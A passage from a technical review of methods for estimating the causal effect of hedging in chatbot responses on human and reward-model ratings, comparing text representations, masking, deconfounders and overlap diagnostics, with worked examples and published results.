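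Human raters see the text, not the vector h, so adjusting their ratings for h need not give exactly zero. If the rating is a linear function of h plus a remainder, the coefficient on hedging reflects only the remainder, the part of the raters' reaction that h doesn't capture. If raters dislike hedges and the reward model has learned this accurately, the coefficient could be close to zero. That would be evidence that the reward model had learned the raters' penalty, not that the raters didn't penalize hedging.

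Embeddings from an unrelated language model can also contain mediators. In the Canberra example, adjusting for an embedding that measured length and apparent correctness perfectly, but not tone, would shrink the estimated effect of the hedge prefix from −1.0 to −0.4.

### An unidentified effect need not look like zero

When overlap is poor, the data can't determine the effect once the analyst adjusts for the embedding, so the estimate depends on other choices. Poor overlap alone doesn't push estimates towards zero. For the same true effect of −1, the examples so far have given estimates of −0.01, −0.5, −3.4 and −10.

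A regression without a penalty can be right on average. If it includes the hedge label and an exact copy, many statistics programs drop one of the two. If the program drops the copy, the regression of scores on hedging and difficulty gives −1. This is correct only because the copy doesn't affect scores in the example. If every hedged response also had a typo, and the typos rather than hedging caused the lower scores, the regression would still give −1.

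With an imperfect copy, the regression doesn't need to drop anything. Suppose the linear model is correct, the effect is constant, and the embedding contains no mediators. The estimate is then unbiased, and with residual standard deviation σ its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,\text{Var}(T)\,(1 - R^2)}}$$

where R² is the share of the variation in hedging that the other variables explain. In the example, σ is 2 and Var(T) is 0.25. With difficulty alone, R² is 0.36 and the standard error is 0.16. Adding the flag that is right 99% of the time raises R² to 0.961 and the standard error to 0.64. At an R² of 0.999 it would be 4. Across repeated samples, these estimates would scatter widely around −1 without gathering near zero.

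The standard error of 0.64 is smaller than the 1.13 from the earlier calculation because the regression assumes that a hedge has the same effect in every response. D'Amour and colleagues explain that under this assumption, overlap is necessary for only some of the responses, since the effect estimated from those responses applies to the rest. The assumption is hard to defend for hedging because its effect may depend on whether the answer is right.

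They also discuss the assumption that scores depend on the adjustment variables only through a simpler summary. If the text affects the score only through difficulty and the hedge, difficulty is such a summary, and adjusting for the rest of the embedding is unnecessary. The propensity scores given difficulty are 0.2 and 0.8, so overlap is fine. But it is hard to find such a summary without knowing in advance which properties of the text matter.

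Researchers can sometimes identify an effect without overlap. Ding's textbook describes *regression discontinuity*, a method first used to study a merit certificate that students received if their test score was above a threshold. The score completely determined who received the certificate, but students just above and just below the threshold were otherwise similar.

The same design could work for hedging if a chatbot automatically added "I'm not sure" whenever its internal confidence was below 60%. No two answers with the same confidence would differ in hedging, but comparing ratings just below and just above 60% would still show the hedge's effect, provided that ratings would otherwise change smoothly with confidence. The estimate would apply only to answers near the threshold. A threshold in the analyst's own labelling rule, such as counting a response as hedged if it has three or more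 hedge words, would not work because readers would see only one more hedge word, not the label.

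## Which text representations keep the confounders and leave out the hedging?

The 1,000 invented responses come with a label for the difficulty of each question, and adjusting for that label gives the right answer. Real logs have only the text, so an analyst needs to turn it into a summary that, like the difficulty label, contains the confounders but doesn't show whether a response is hedged. Some researchers train a network to keep only what helps predict the rating. Others remove the treatment words before any model processes the text.

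### Two predicted ratings instead of the text

Gui and Veitch reduce each text X to two numbers:

$$\eta(X) = \big(\mu_0(X),\ \mu_1(X)\big)$$

μ₀(X) is the expected rating if the response is unhedged, and μ₁(X) is the expected rating if it is hedged, given everything else in the text. Words that express only the hedge should not affect either number, because hedging is held fixed in each. Topic, accuracy and anything else that matters to raters do affect them. Gui and Veitch prove that adjusting for μ₀(X) and μ₁(X) is enough to identify their controlled direct effect.

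In the running example, the pair does the work of the difficulty label:

| Question | Expected if unhedged | Expected if hedged | Hedged responses | Unhedged responses | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 7 | 100 | 400 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 4 | 3 | 400 | 100 | 0.8 |

The proof requires overlap in the text that remains after the hedge is removed, and this condition can fail. In the headache example, if only hedged answers advise seeing a doctor, the advice reveals that an answer was hedged, and the log has no unhedged answer with the same advice for comparison.

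The method is called the *treatment-ignorant (TI) estimator*, and it has three steps:

1. Fine-tune DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict ratings. One output predicts the unhedged rating and another the hedged rating. A third output predicts the treatment, but its only purpose is to stop the network from discarding confounders during training.
2. Estimate the propensity score from the two predicted ratings alone.
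3. Combine the predictions in a doubly robust formula for the hedged responses:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_1}\Big[\sum_{\text{hedged}} \big(Y_i - \hat{\mu}_0(X_i)\big) - \sum_{\text{unhedged}} \frac{\hat{e}_i}{1-\hat{e}_i}\big(Y_i - \hat{\mu}_0(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

A propensity score is much easier to estimate from two numbers than from a whole text, so the outcome model's error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), instead of n^(−1/2), for the confidence intervals to be valid in large samples. With 10,000 responses, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01, ignoring constants.

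Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, with five-star reviews as the treated group and one- or two-star reviews as the untreated group. They simulated the outcome so that the true effect was either 1 or 0, and the only confounder was whether the product was a CD. The method's average bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.114 across eight settings. An estimator that used only the predicted ratings, without propensity scores, had biases from 0.076 to 0.563.

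The 95% confidence intervals were less successful. They contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, though the rival estimator's intervals contained it in at most 2%. When the true effect was zero, the TI intervals excluded zero in 19% to 43% of runs, so a statistically significant estimate from this method would be weak evidence that hedging has an effect. Gui and Veitch suspect that the outcome model was still too inaccurate and that the intervals leave out the uncertainty from fitting it.

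Small prediction errors can also put information about hedging back into the representation. Suppose the network predicts an unhedged rating of 8.0 for the unhedged easy responses but 7.9 for the hedged ones, which it never saw in unhedged form. The difference is only 0.1, but a flexible propensity model can use it to tell the two groups apart. The estimated propensity scores then go to 0 and 1, and the unhedged responses get no weight in the formula, so nothing corrects the network's predictions.

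Hedging also comes in degrees. If answers with three hedges get lower ratings than answers with one, a network trained on hedged answers will learn to count hedges. A predicted pair such as (8, 6) might then occur only for heavily hedged answers to easy questions, and would reveal the treatment even if the predictions were accurate.

### A summary learned from the ratings alone

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, start from the internal state of the language model that produced the text. They set the model to choose its words without randomness, so the internal state R fully determines the text. It therefore determines the treatment too, and adjusting for R directly would leave no overlap. Instead they look for a *deconfounder*, a smaller summary f(R) that predicts the average rating as well as R does once the treatment is known:

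$$E[Y \mid T, f(R)] = E[Y \mid T, R]$$

The procedure, applied to hedging, would be as follows:

1. Have an open-weight language model generate each response, or repeat an existing response word for word, and save its internal vector at the last token.
2. Train a network that compresses this vector into f(R) and then predicts the rating through separate outputs for hedged and unhedged responses. The only training objective is the squared error of the predicted ratings.
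3. Fit a propensity model to f(R), never to R, on a different part of the training data.
4. Compute the doubly robust estimate on responses that neither model has seen, then rotate the parts of the data and average.

Unlike Gui and Veitch's training, step 2 doesn't train the network to predict the treatment. Imai and Nakamura argue that including this prediction defeats the purpose of the summary. R determines the treatment, so a summary that predicts the treatment as well as R does must have propensity scores of 0 and 1. When the network learns only from ratings, a hedge flag doesn't improve its predictions, because every response used to train the "hedged" output has the same flag.

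However, the objective doesn't remove the flag either. The full vector R trivially satisfies the deconfounder equation, so whether the flag is removed depends on how much the network compresses R. In their simulations the deconfounder had 2,048 entries, half as many as the original vector, which is more than enough to encode whether a response hedges. The number of hedges also varies within the hedged group, so training favors keeping that number if it affects ratings.

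The main assumption is *separability*, which means that one can change the treatment without changing the confounders, and that the confounders do not determine the treatment. Imai and Nakamura illustrate it with short sentences. If the treatment is a male pronoun and the confounder is the word "lawyer" or "doctor", the assumption holds because "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer". If the treatment is "Mr." and the confounder is a male pronoun, it fails because "Mrs. Park loves her children" has to become "Mr. Park loves his children", which changes the confounder too. Deleting "I think" from an answer doesn't change its topic or correctness, so hedging is separable from those, but it is less clearly separable from politeness or length.

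Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3 write 4,000 biographies of imaginary politicians and simulated ratings for them. When the treatment was a mention of military service and the confounders were a topic and the sentiment of the text, their 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When the treatment and confounder were two topics with many words in common, every method, including theirs, did badly. All the runs used the same biographies and differed only in the random noise in the ratings, so the good results may partly depend on these particular texts.

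They also reanalysed a real experiment in which people rated politicians' biographies from 0 to 100. Of the 5,291 ratings, 362 were for a biography that mentioned the military. The deconfounder method estimated that mentioning the military raised ratings by 4.9 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). Gui and Veitch's method estimated an increase of 45.7 points, and a version using only its outcome model estimated a decrease of 4.3 points, with an interval just 0.07 points wide. The true effect is unknown, but 46 points on a 100-point scale is hard to believe. All 5,291 propensity scores from the Gui–Veitch method were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

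Repeating the text is practical for a log of chatbot responses because the responses can come from a closed model, as long as an open model can reproduce them. In the simulations, repeated texts also gave less variable estimates than newly generated ones. The analyst should have the model repeat the user's question too, since its difficulty may not be clear from the response.

The choice of representation can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, studied 75,324 posts on the Chinese social network Weibo to find out whether having a post censored leads to more censorship later. They found that it does when they used the internal states of Llama 3 to represent the posts. An embedding model from the Qwen3 family gave similar results, but an older one, Sentence-BERT, gave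 an estimate with the opposite sign. Censorship is not part of a post's wording, so this comparison tests how well the representations keep the confounders, not whether they leave out the treatment.

### Deleting the treatment words

Neubrander and colleagues remove the treatment from the text before any model learns a representation of it. Suppose that, once we know the confounders Z, the remaining text W⁻ gives no further information about whether the original was hedged. They prove that any representation b computed from W⁻ then has propensity scores that are averages of the true ones:

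$$P(T=1 \mid b(W^-)) = E\big[P(T=1 \mid Z) \mid b(W^-)\big]$$

In the running example, the true propensity scores are 0.2 and 0.8, so every propensity score from such a representation would lie between those values. Overlap would therefore hold however rich the representation is.

The simplest way to remove the treatment is to delete every word on a list. This suits *topic models*, which ignore word order and describe a document as a mixture of topics, each a set of words with probabilities. Neubrander and colleagues simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5 and 20 topics, including one of treatment words and one of control words. In one analysis, they adjusted for all 20 topics. In another, they deleted the most common words of the treatment and control topics and fitted 18 topics to the remaining text. In a third, they used LEACE, which removes from a representation everything that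 linearly predicts a chosen label.

| Adjustment | Propensity scores outside 0.1–0.9 | Bias of weighting (IPW) | Bias of outcome regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| All 20 topics | 99.98% | 0.090 | 0.019 |
| Treatment words deleted | 1.7% | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| LEACE | 0.02% | 0.110 | 0.110 |

Deleting the words almost eliminated the extreme propensity scores and removed more than 90% of the bias. Deletion helped outcome regression less because the simulated outcomes were linear in the topics, so regression on all 20 topics was already nearly unbiased. It mainly made the regression estimates less variable. In one of the additional simulations, regression on the unmasked topics was so accurate that deletion didn't improve it.

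### Why LEACE returned the raw difference

LEACE gave the best overlap in the table but did not adjust for the confounders at all. It erases everything in the embedding that linearly predicts hedging, and because the confounders also predict hedging, it erases the information needed to adjust for them.

The running example shows how this works. Suppose a representation has two entries: "hard", which is 1 for hard questions, and "flag", which is 1 for hedged responses. Hard questions make up 80% of the hedged responses and 20% of the unhedged ones. The only combination of the two entries that is uncorrelated with hedging, apart from its scale, is

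$$r = \text{hard} - 0.6 \times \text{flag}$$

which averages 0.2 in both groups. This is what LEACE would leave. The true scores are 8 − T − 4 × hard, and since flag equals T, we can substitute hard = r + 0.6T:

$$\text{score} = 8 - T - 4(r + 0.6T) = 8 - 3.4T - 4r$$

A regression on T and r therefore gives −3.4, the raw difference. Weighting gives the same estimate because a logistic regression can't predict hedging from r, so every response gets the same propensity score.

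A more flexible model, such as a random forest or neural network, would have the opposite problem, because it could recover the treatment perfectly from r. LEACE removes only linear information. In this example r equals −0.6 or 0.4 for hedged responses and 0 or 1 for unhedged ones, so its exact value still shows whether a response is hedged.

The hedging direction that Fein and colleagues found in reward models is a better one to remove, because they computed it from hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers. In the example, those pairs would differ only in the flag, so removing the direction would leave "hard" untouched and the regression would give −1. An analyst could compute such a direction for any embedding model from a few hundred edited responses and remove it from the embeddings of the logged responses. The direction may still contain more than hedging, as it apparently did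 in one of the five reward models.

### Replacing the words and training on the gaps

Deletion works less well when a language model computes the representation, because the gaps are visible. "It might rain" becomes "It rain", and only a missing word explains the grammar. Neubrander and colleagues therefore replace each listed word with a placeholder, which keeps the word order and context. They fine-tune DistilBERT on the masked texts with four training objectives:

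$$L = \lambda_Q L_{\text{outcome}} + L_{\text{treatment}} + \lambda_P L_{\text{overlap}} + L_{\text{language}}$$

- The outcome loss is the error in predicting the rating.
- The treatment loss is the error in predicting the treatment. It encourages the network to keep confounders.
- The overlap penalty is zero while the predicted propensity score ê is between α and 1 − α, and otherwise equals the squared distance to the nearer limit. With α = 0.1, a prediction of 0.98 costs 0.08² = 0.0064.
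- The language loss is the error in guessing randomly hidden words that are not on the list, which preserves the network's general knowledge of language.

After every pass through the data, the weight on the overlap penalty increases if more than 10% of the validation set's propensity scores are out of range, and decreases if fewer are. The final estimate comes from an outcome regression, so the propensity scores influence the representation but are not used as weights in that regression.

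The network is trained on masked texts, but for the final estimate it reads the original texts, with the treatment words back in place, because the placeholders can themselves reveal the treatment. If every hedged response contains a placeholder and no unhedged response does, the network learns during training that a placeholder means "hedged". It can't use that shortcut on the original texts, which have no placeholders, and it couldn't learn a shortcut from the hedge words because they were masked during training. In the tests with numerical outcomes, reading the original texts raised the share of propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 from about 18% to about 87% and cut the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true effect) by more than 60%. With yes-or-no outcomes the advantage was less consistent, and under strong confounding the masked texts gave the smaller error.

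These tests used about 13,500 Amazon products in health and personal care. The treatment was whether the reviews contained words from a positive list or a negative one, and the researchers simulated the outcomes from real features of the reviews. The table shows mean squared errors over 100 runs, so smaller is better.

| Method | Yes/no outcome, weak confounding | Yes/no, strong | Numerical outcome, weak | Numerical, strong | Propensity scores in range |
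|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.023 | 0.055 | 0.367 | 1.124 | – |
| TextCause | 0.024 | 0.057 | 0.275 | 0.613 | – |
| Gui and Veitch, trimmed | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.062 | 2–6% |
| Gui and Veitch, winsorised | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 2–6% |
| Masking and penalty | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.044 | 87–98% |
| Masking only | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.052 | 16–27% |
| Penalty only | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.065 | 76–91% |

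With Gui and Veitch's method, only 2% to 6% of the propensity scores were in range, and at least 85% were exactly 0 or 1. This may be partly because Neubrander and colleagues estimated the scores with a random forest, which can return exact zeros and ones, while Gui and Veitch had used a smoother method. But Imai and Nakamura used the smoother method on the biographies and still got extreme scores for every observation, so the random forest is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

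TextCause, Pryzant and colleagues' method, gave estimates close to the raw difference when the outcome was yes or no. Neubrander and colleagues suggest that it discards confounders because its training doesn't reward keeping information about the treatment. Imai and Nakamura train only on ratings, so by that reasoning their method could have the same weakness, but it doesn't appear in their simulations when separability holds.

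Masking seems to matter more than the penalty. Without the penalty, only 16% to 27% of propensity scores were in range, but the errors were about as small or smaller in three of the four settings. The penalty can do harm because it pushes extreme propensity scores toward the middle, whether treatment words or real confounding made them extreme. With a yes-or-no outcome and strong confounding, it more than doubled the mean squared error. But the penalty alone needs no word list, and it still did better than the raw difference in every setting.

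### Masking hedges is harder than masking sentiment

In the Amazon test, both groups of reviews contain listed words, so both have placeholders. The same is true in a comparison of hedges with words such as "really". But in a comparison of hedged with plain responses, the placeholders reveal the treatment, because a plain response has nothing to mask. The network would then have to ignore what it learned about placeholders when it processes the original text. It would also have to treat "I think" as uninformative, even though the phrase appeared many times in DistilBERT's pretraining data.

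Hedges missing from the list cause a more basic problem. Suppose people have labelled the 1,000 responses, and after masking, 60% of the hedged ones contain an unlisted hedge, such as "I wouldn't bet on it", while none of the unhedged ones do.

| Masked text | Hedged | Unhedged | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or hard, hedge remains | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy, no hedge remains | 40 | 400 | 0.09 |
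| Hard, no hedge remains | 160 | 100 | 0.62 |

The 300 responses in the first row have no comparison group. The leak also removes so many hedged responses from the easy questions in the other rows that the propensity score there falls below 0.1, leaving only 260 of the 1,000 responses in the usual range.

If the word list defines the treatment, unlisted hedges are part of the rest of the text, and the analysis should hold them fixed. The estimate is then the effect of the listed words alone. But the text representation still leaks information about the treatment if responses with listed hedges tend to have unlisted ones too.

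Neubrander and colleagues prove that overlap gets worse gradually as such leaks grow. If ε is the average gap between a response's actual propensity score and the one that confounding alone would produce, then the share of responses with scores more than d outside the true range is at most ε/d. For example, if the average gap is 0.02, at most 20% of responses can be more than 0.1 outside the range. However, nobody can calculate ε from data, and Neubrander and colleagues leave the effect of imperfect word lists for future work.

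Masking a longer list of hedge words lets less hedging leak into the representation but may also hide confounders. For example, "possible" is a hedge in "a possible explanation" but part of the subject matter in "possible side effects", so masking it everywhere would remove some of the evidence that a response is about medicine.

### Selecting words and cutting passages

Zhang and Cai use a different approach, *text rationalisation*, in which a network learns which words to keep. A selector gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, and the weighted text then predicts both the treatment and the outcome. One penalty favours small selections. Another makes use of the two prediction errors:

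$$r_T = T - \hat{e}, \qquad r_Y = Y - \hat{\mu}_T$$

If the selected words contain all the confounding, and the outcome is a predictable part plus independent noise, these errors should be unrelated. The penalty is HSIC, a statistic whose population value is zero when two variables are independent and positive otherwise. A positive value means the selection has left something out, but zero doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

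Zhang and Cai tested the method on hospital notes, with simulated treatments and outcomes that depended on a few words such as "sepsis" and "shock". With their method, 10.7% of propensity scores were extreme (below 0.03 or above 0.97), compared with 28.9% and 31.0% for two established neural-network methods. Without the HSIC penalty the figure was 17.4%, and with neither penalty it was 29.6%. The full method's doubly robust intervals contained the true effect in 90% of runs. A third comparison method, DIVA, had only 1.5% extreme scores, but its doubly robust estimates had nearly twice the bias.

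With a real treatment, intravenous fluids, selection made the estimates agree better. Using a model that combined the notes with structured data such as age and lab results, three estimators put the effect on readmission at 0.06, 0.74 and −0.23. With selection, the same estimators gave −0.05, 0.02 and −0.03. This suggests that selection makes the estimates more stable, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, because the true effect is unknown.

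The method would probably select the hedges if applied to hedging, because the treatment is part of the text and the hedges predict it best. A few hedges are enough, so they also fit the method's preference for small selections. Once they predict the treatment perfectly, r_T is zero for every response, and so is the HSIC penalty, even if the selection has missed confounders. Rationalisation could therefore be used after masking, but not instead of it. Even then it may work poorly on preference data, because answer quality depends on the whole response. When Zhang and Cai spread the confounding over the entire document, selecting words gave more bias than using all of them.

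An earlier proposal, *text distillation*, cuts out the parts of a document that reflect the treatment. In *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022) generated documents with the language model GPT-2. Some paragraphs reflected the treatment, others a hidden confounder, and the rest neither. The true treatment effect was 5.

| Text used for adjustment | Estimated effect |
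|---|---|
| None | −2.3 |
| Whole documents | −7.0 |
| Treatment paragraphs removed | 3.5 |
| Treatment and confounder paragraphs removed | −2.9 |

Adjusting for the whole text gave a worse estimate than ignoring the text. When Daoud and colleagues removed the right paragraphs, the estimate's 95% interval, 1.2 to 5.8, included the true effect of 5. But they knew which paragraphs to remove because they had generated them, and removing too much text gave an estimate slightly further from the truth than using none.

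Hedges rarely come in separate paragraphs. Cutting the sentence "The fever will probably pass in a few days" removes the medical content along with "probably". Daoud and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of separation fails when the treatment affects the whole tone of a text, as hedging does in a long answer that weighs two possibilities throughout.

### Rewriting every response before embedding it

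Neubrander and colleagues' theorem covers any change to the text that removes the treatment and keeps the confounders, so it doesn't require a word list. An analyst could have a language model rewrite every logged response in plain, unhedged wording, then embed the rewrites and adjust the original ratings for those embeddings. Unlike a rewriting experiment, this method needs no new ratings, so it can be used with old human ratings.

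Rewriting would avoid several of the problems above. A rewriter can recognise "I wouldn't bet on it" as a hedge even if it isn't on a list. It also leaves no placeholders or broken grammar, since "It might rain" becomes "It will rain". The rewrite lacks the extra words that a hedge adds, so adjusting for the rewrite's length would not remove the part of the hedge's effect that comes from making the response longer.

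The unhedged responses have to go through the rewriter too, even though they need no change. Otherwise the rewriter's tidier style would distinguish the responses that used to be hedged. Some traces of the hedging may remain even then. If the rewriter turns "it might be worth calling a doctor" into "call a doctor", and few unhedged responses originally gave such blunt advice, bluntness would suggest that a response used to be hedged. None of these studies tests this approach on hedging.

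Imai and Nakamura's method could also use the rewrites as input. The network would then learn from ratings alone, on text with the hedges removed, so neither the rewriting nor the network would have to remove all the treatment information by itself.

### Scores without noise

Gui and Veitch's theorem about confidence intervals and Imai and Nakamura's theorem both assume that outcomes vary around their expected values by at least some minimum amount. Human ratings satisfy this condition because two people can rate the same response differently, but a reward model with fixed parameters always gives the same text the same score, so no variation remains once the text is known. Adding random noise to the scores would satisfy the condition but provide no information about hedging.

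The logs don't contain the score each response would get in the other state, hedged or unhedged, so a network has to extrapolate it from other responses. Suppose two networks read the full text and reproduce all 1,000 logged scores exactly. For the hedged easy responses, which scored 7, one network predicts an unhedged score of 8, implying an effect of −1, and the other predicts 10, implying an effect of −3. We can't tell from the logged scores which is right, because the networks' output for unhedged responses was never fitted to hedged texts. The doubly robust correction doesn't help, because the second network predicts unhedged scores of 10 for the hedged easy responses and 8 for the unhedged ones. These predictions separate the groups completely, so the correction gives the unhedged responses no weight.

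A representation without the hedge rules out the second network. If a hedged and an unhedged response have the same representation, the network must predict the same unhedged score for both, and the log contains that score for the unhedged one. The estimate's quality then depends on whether the two responses are alike in everything else that affects the score.

An analyst with access to the reward model can delete the hedge, score the edited text and see whether it gets 8 or 10. Logged reward-model scores are therefore most useful for testing these methods, because the analyst can compare each method's estimate with the effect measured by editing. An estimator that cannot recover the effect on a reward model's scores from a log is unlikely to do better with human ratings from the same log.

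## How can a true null be told from an absorbed effect?

When adjustment moves an estimate close to zero, it may have removed confounding and left a true effect of zero, or it may have removed a real effect of hedging. The estimate and its confidence interval can look the same in both cases. The closest real example for hedging comes from complaints about financial companies, and its data are consistent with both explanations.

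### Hedging in 8,000 complaints

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collects customers' complaints and records whether the company responded in time. Neubrander and colleagues asked whether hedging changes the chance of a timely response. From three years of complaints, they paired each complaint that got a late response with the most similar complaint that got a timely one, and kept the 4,000 most similar pairs. They then compared the 25% of complaints with the most hedges relative to truth intensifiers to the 25% with the fewest.

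The table shows the estimated change in the probability of a timely response. The masking method hides hedges and intensifiers while the network learns its representation. The treatment-ignorant (TI) estimator is Gui and Veitch's method.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | −0.033 | – | – |
| Masking | −0.006 | −0.035 to 0.023 | 100% |
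| TextCause | −0.022 | −0.046 to −0.005 | – |
| TI estimator, trimmed | 0.003 | −0.074 to 0.075 | 71% |
| TI estimator, winsorised | −0.017 | −0.096 to 0.052 | 71% |

Neubrander and colleagues conclude that hedging has no effect on timely response, partly because masking and the TI estimator agree. They suggest that two known tendencies cancel out: readers engage more with confident writing, but polite complaints get faster responses. They suspect that TextCause, the only method whose interval excludes zero, adjusted too little.

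The evidence for a null is weaker than that. The masking interval includes the raw difference of −0.033, so the data don't clearly show that adjustment changed the estimate, let alone why. The TI intervals are more than twice as wide, so their agreement with masking adds little evidence. The raw difference is also uncertain. If the quarters were taken within the 8,000 complaints, each group has about 2,000, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.016.

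The pairing may also have removed part of the effect before any adjustment. Each pair has one complaint that got a timely response and one that got a late response. If the two complaints in every pair had the same hedging label, half of the hedged complaints and half of the unhedged ones would have timely responses, and the difference would be zero whatever the true effect. Real pairs don't match this closely, but if the similarity measure reflects hedging at all, choosing the most similar pairs pushes the raw difference towards zero.

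The estimator could shrink the estimated effect further. The masking estimate comes from outcome regression, with no correction for prediction errors. Because the pairing makes timely and late cases look alike, the text may hardly predict the outcome. A network that has learned little would predict about 50% for both hedged and unhedged complaints, which also gives an estimate near zero.

The 100% in the last column is little evidence about any of this, because training penalised propensity scores outside that range. In simulations by Neubrander and colleagues with a numerical outcome and strong confounding, fixed penalty weights of 300 and 1,000 both put 100% of the scores in range, but the mean squared error was 0.040 with the smaller weight and 0.105 with the larger one. The larger weight also gave a bias of 0.245, in the same direction as the raw difference's bias of 1.060, which suggests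 that the penalty had erased some of the confounders. Such erasure moves an estimate towards the raw difference, so it doesn't explain why the complaint estimate moved away from it.

Confounders outside the text are another problem. Egami and colleagues, who studied 113,424 complaints from the same source, worry that some people may be less able to help the CFPB resolve their case and may write different kinds of complaint. They add that minority complainants may get slower responses and write about different topics. No text representation fully captures such differences, however well it handles hedging.

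### An adjustment that reversed the sign

Adjustment doesn't always shrink estimates. Gui and Veitch used the same complaint database to study whether politeness affects the chance of a response within 15 days.

| Method | Effect of politeness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | −0.038 | −0.068 to −0.007 |
| Outcome model only | 0.195 | 0.191 to 0.199 |
| TI estimator | 0.200 | 0.171 to 0.229 |

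They conclude that politeness makes a timely reply more likely, which fits common sense, but their estimate is surprisingly far from the raw difference. If politeness raises the probability by 0.200 and the raw difference is −0.038, then the other properties of polite complaints must lower it by 0.238. It is unclear which properties would cause that much confounding.

Poor overlap could also produce a large estimate, and may have done so when Imai and Nakamura applied the same method to politicians' biographies. The narrow intervals are not reassuring either, because the TI intervals excluded the true effect too often in Gui and Veitch's own simulations.

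The politeness result shows that embedding-based adjustment doesn't automatically push estimates to zero, but the near-zero estimate for hedging could still be wrong.

### How well does the representation predict hedging?

A useful first check is the error rate of a classifier that predicts hedging from the representation. The error rate can be very low either because the representation encodes the hedge itself or because confounding is strong.

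Li, Culotta and Mattei (2025), in *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*, use the classifier's accuracy to gauge confounding. They studied how topics in reviews of American schools affect the schools' average ratings. To estimate the effect of bullying, for example, they labelled a school as treated if any review mentioned it, then set those reviews aside and adjusted for the text of the others. In simulations, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 58% with no confounding to 83% with the strongest confounding.

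This works because the reviews that define the treatment are not in the text used for adjustment. With hedging, the classifier's high accuracy may come from the hedges themselves. To check, an analyst can remove the hedge from a response, embed the edited text and apply the same classifier. The edit leaves the question and the correctness of the answer unchanged, so if the propensity score falls from 0.95 to 0.10, the representation encodes the hedge, unless the edit changed something else.

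Neubrander and colleagues made a similar comparison in one simulation. They averaged the representations of the same documents with and without the treatment words, then measured the cosine similarity between the two averages, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity stayed around 0.84 when they trained on the full text with the overlap penalty, and was lowest when they trained on the full text without the penalty. They call this result exploratory.

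Propensity scores also need to be calibrated: among responses with a score of 0.9, about 90% should be hedged. Neural networks are often overconfident, so some extreme scores may reflect the classifier rather than the data. Li and colleagues correct this with *temperature scaling*. If z is the network's raw output for hedging, the corrected score is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/M}}$$

where M is the value that makes the treatment labels in a separate validation set most probable. With z = 4, the score is 0.98 when M is 1 and 0.88 when M is 2. The weight of an unhedged response with that score falls from about 56 to 8. In their simulations, this correction made inverse propensity weighting more accurate in every setting. If scores are still extreme after calibration, the lack of overlap is probably real.

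Calibration matters just as much when a penalty has pushed the scores into range. If 99% of the responses with a penalised score of 0.85 are hedged, the scores look moderate, but the representation still separates hedged from unhedged responses. A new classifier trained on the finished representation, without the penalty, would reveal that separation. For the complaint study, the new classifier's results would be more informative than the 100% figure.

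In the school reviews, the raw effect of bullying on a school's rating was −0.26 standard deviations, and the adjusted effect was −0.16. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to confounders such as poor administration. But their classifier predicted the bullying label with only 53% accuracy, which indicates weak confounding by their own measure. In their simulations without confounding, the adjusted estimates were less accurate than the raw difference. Part of the drop may therefore be overadjustment. When they put more weight on predicting the treatment during training, which had worked better under weak confounding, the estimated effects became larger and closer to the raw ones.

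### Fidelity, overlap and robustness values

Lin and colleagues offer three measures for comparing text representations. *Fidelity*, σ², is the average squared error in predicting the outcome from the treatment and the representation. *Overlap*, ν², is the average squared weight:

$$\sigma^2 = E\big[(Y - \hat{\mu}_T(X))^2\big], \qquad \nu^2 = E\big[w(T, X)^2\big]$$

where X is the representation and w is the inverse propensity weight. Despite the names, smaller values are better for both. A detailed representation usually improves fidelity and worsens overlap.

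These two quantities limit the bias from information that the representation leaves out:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the missing information would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which adding it would increase ν². The *robustness value* is the absolute value of the estimated effect divided by σν. C_Y × C_D would have to reach this value before the missing information could reverse the sign of the estimate.

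In the example of 1,000 responses, suppose again that scores have a standard deviation of 2 within each kind of question. Adjusting for difficulty gives σ = 2 and ν = 2.5, so the robustness value of the estimate of −1 is 1/5 = 0.2. If missing information would explain 4% of the remaining variation in scores (C_Y = 0.2) and increase ν² by 25% (C_D = 0.5), the bias is at most 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Adding the hedge flag that is right 99% of the time raises ν to 17.9, which lowers the robustness value to 0.028 and, for the same C_Y and C_D, raises the limit on the bias to 3.6.

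The robustness value can't help assess a suspected null because it is zero whenever the estimate is zero, however good the data are. The bias bound is more useful because it shows which effects remain possible. In the complaint study, about half of the outcomes are timely, so σ is about 0.5 if the text hardly predicts them. ν is at least 2, its value when every propensity score is 0.5. With σ = 0.5 and ν = 2, if missing information would explain 3% of the remaining variation in outcomes and increase ν² by 3%, the bias could be as large as 0.03. The masking estimate of −0.006 would then be compatible with effects from −0.036 to +0.024, even without sampling error.

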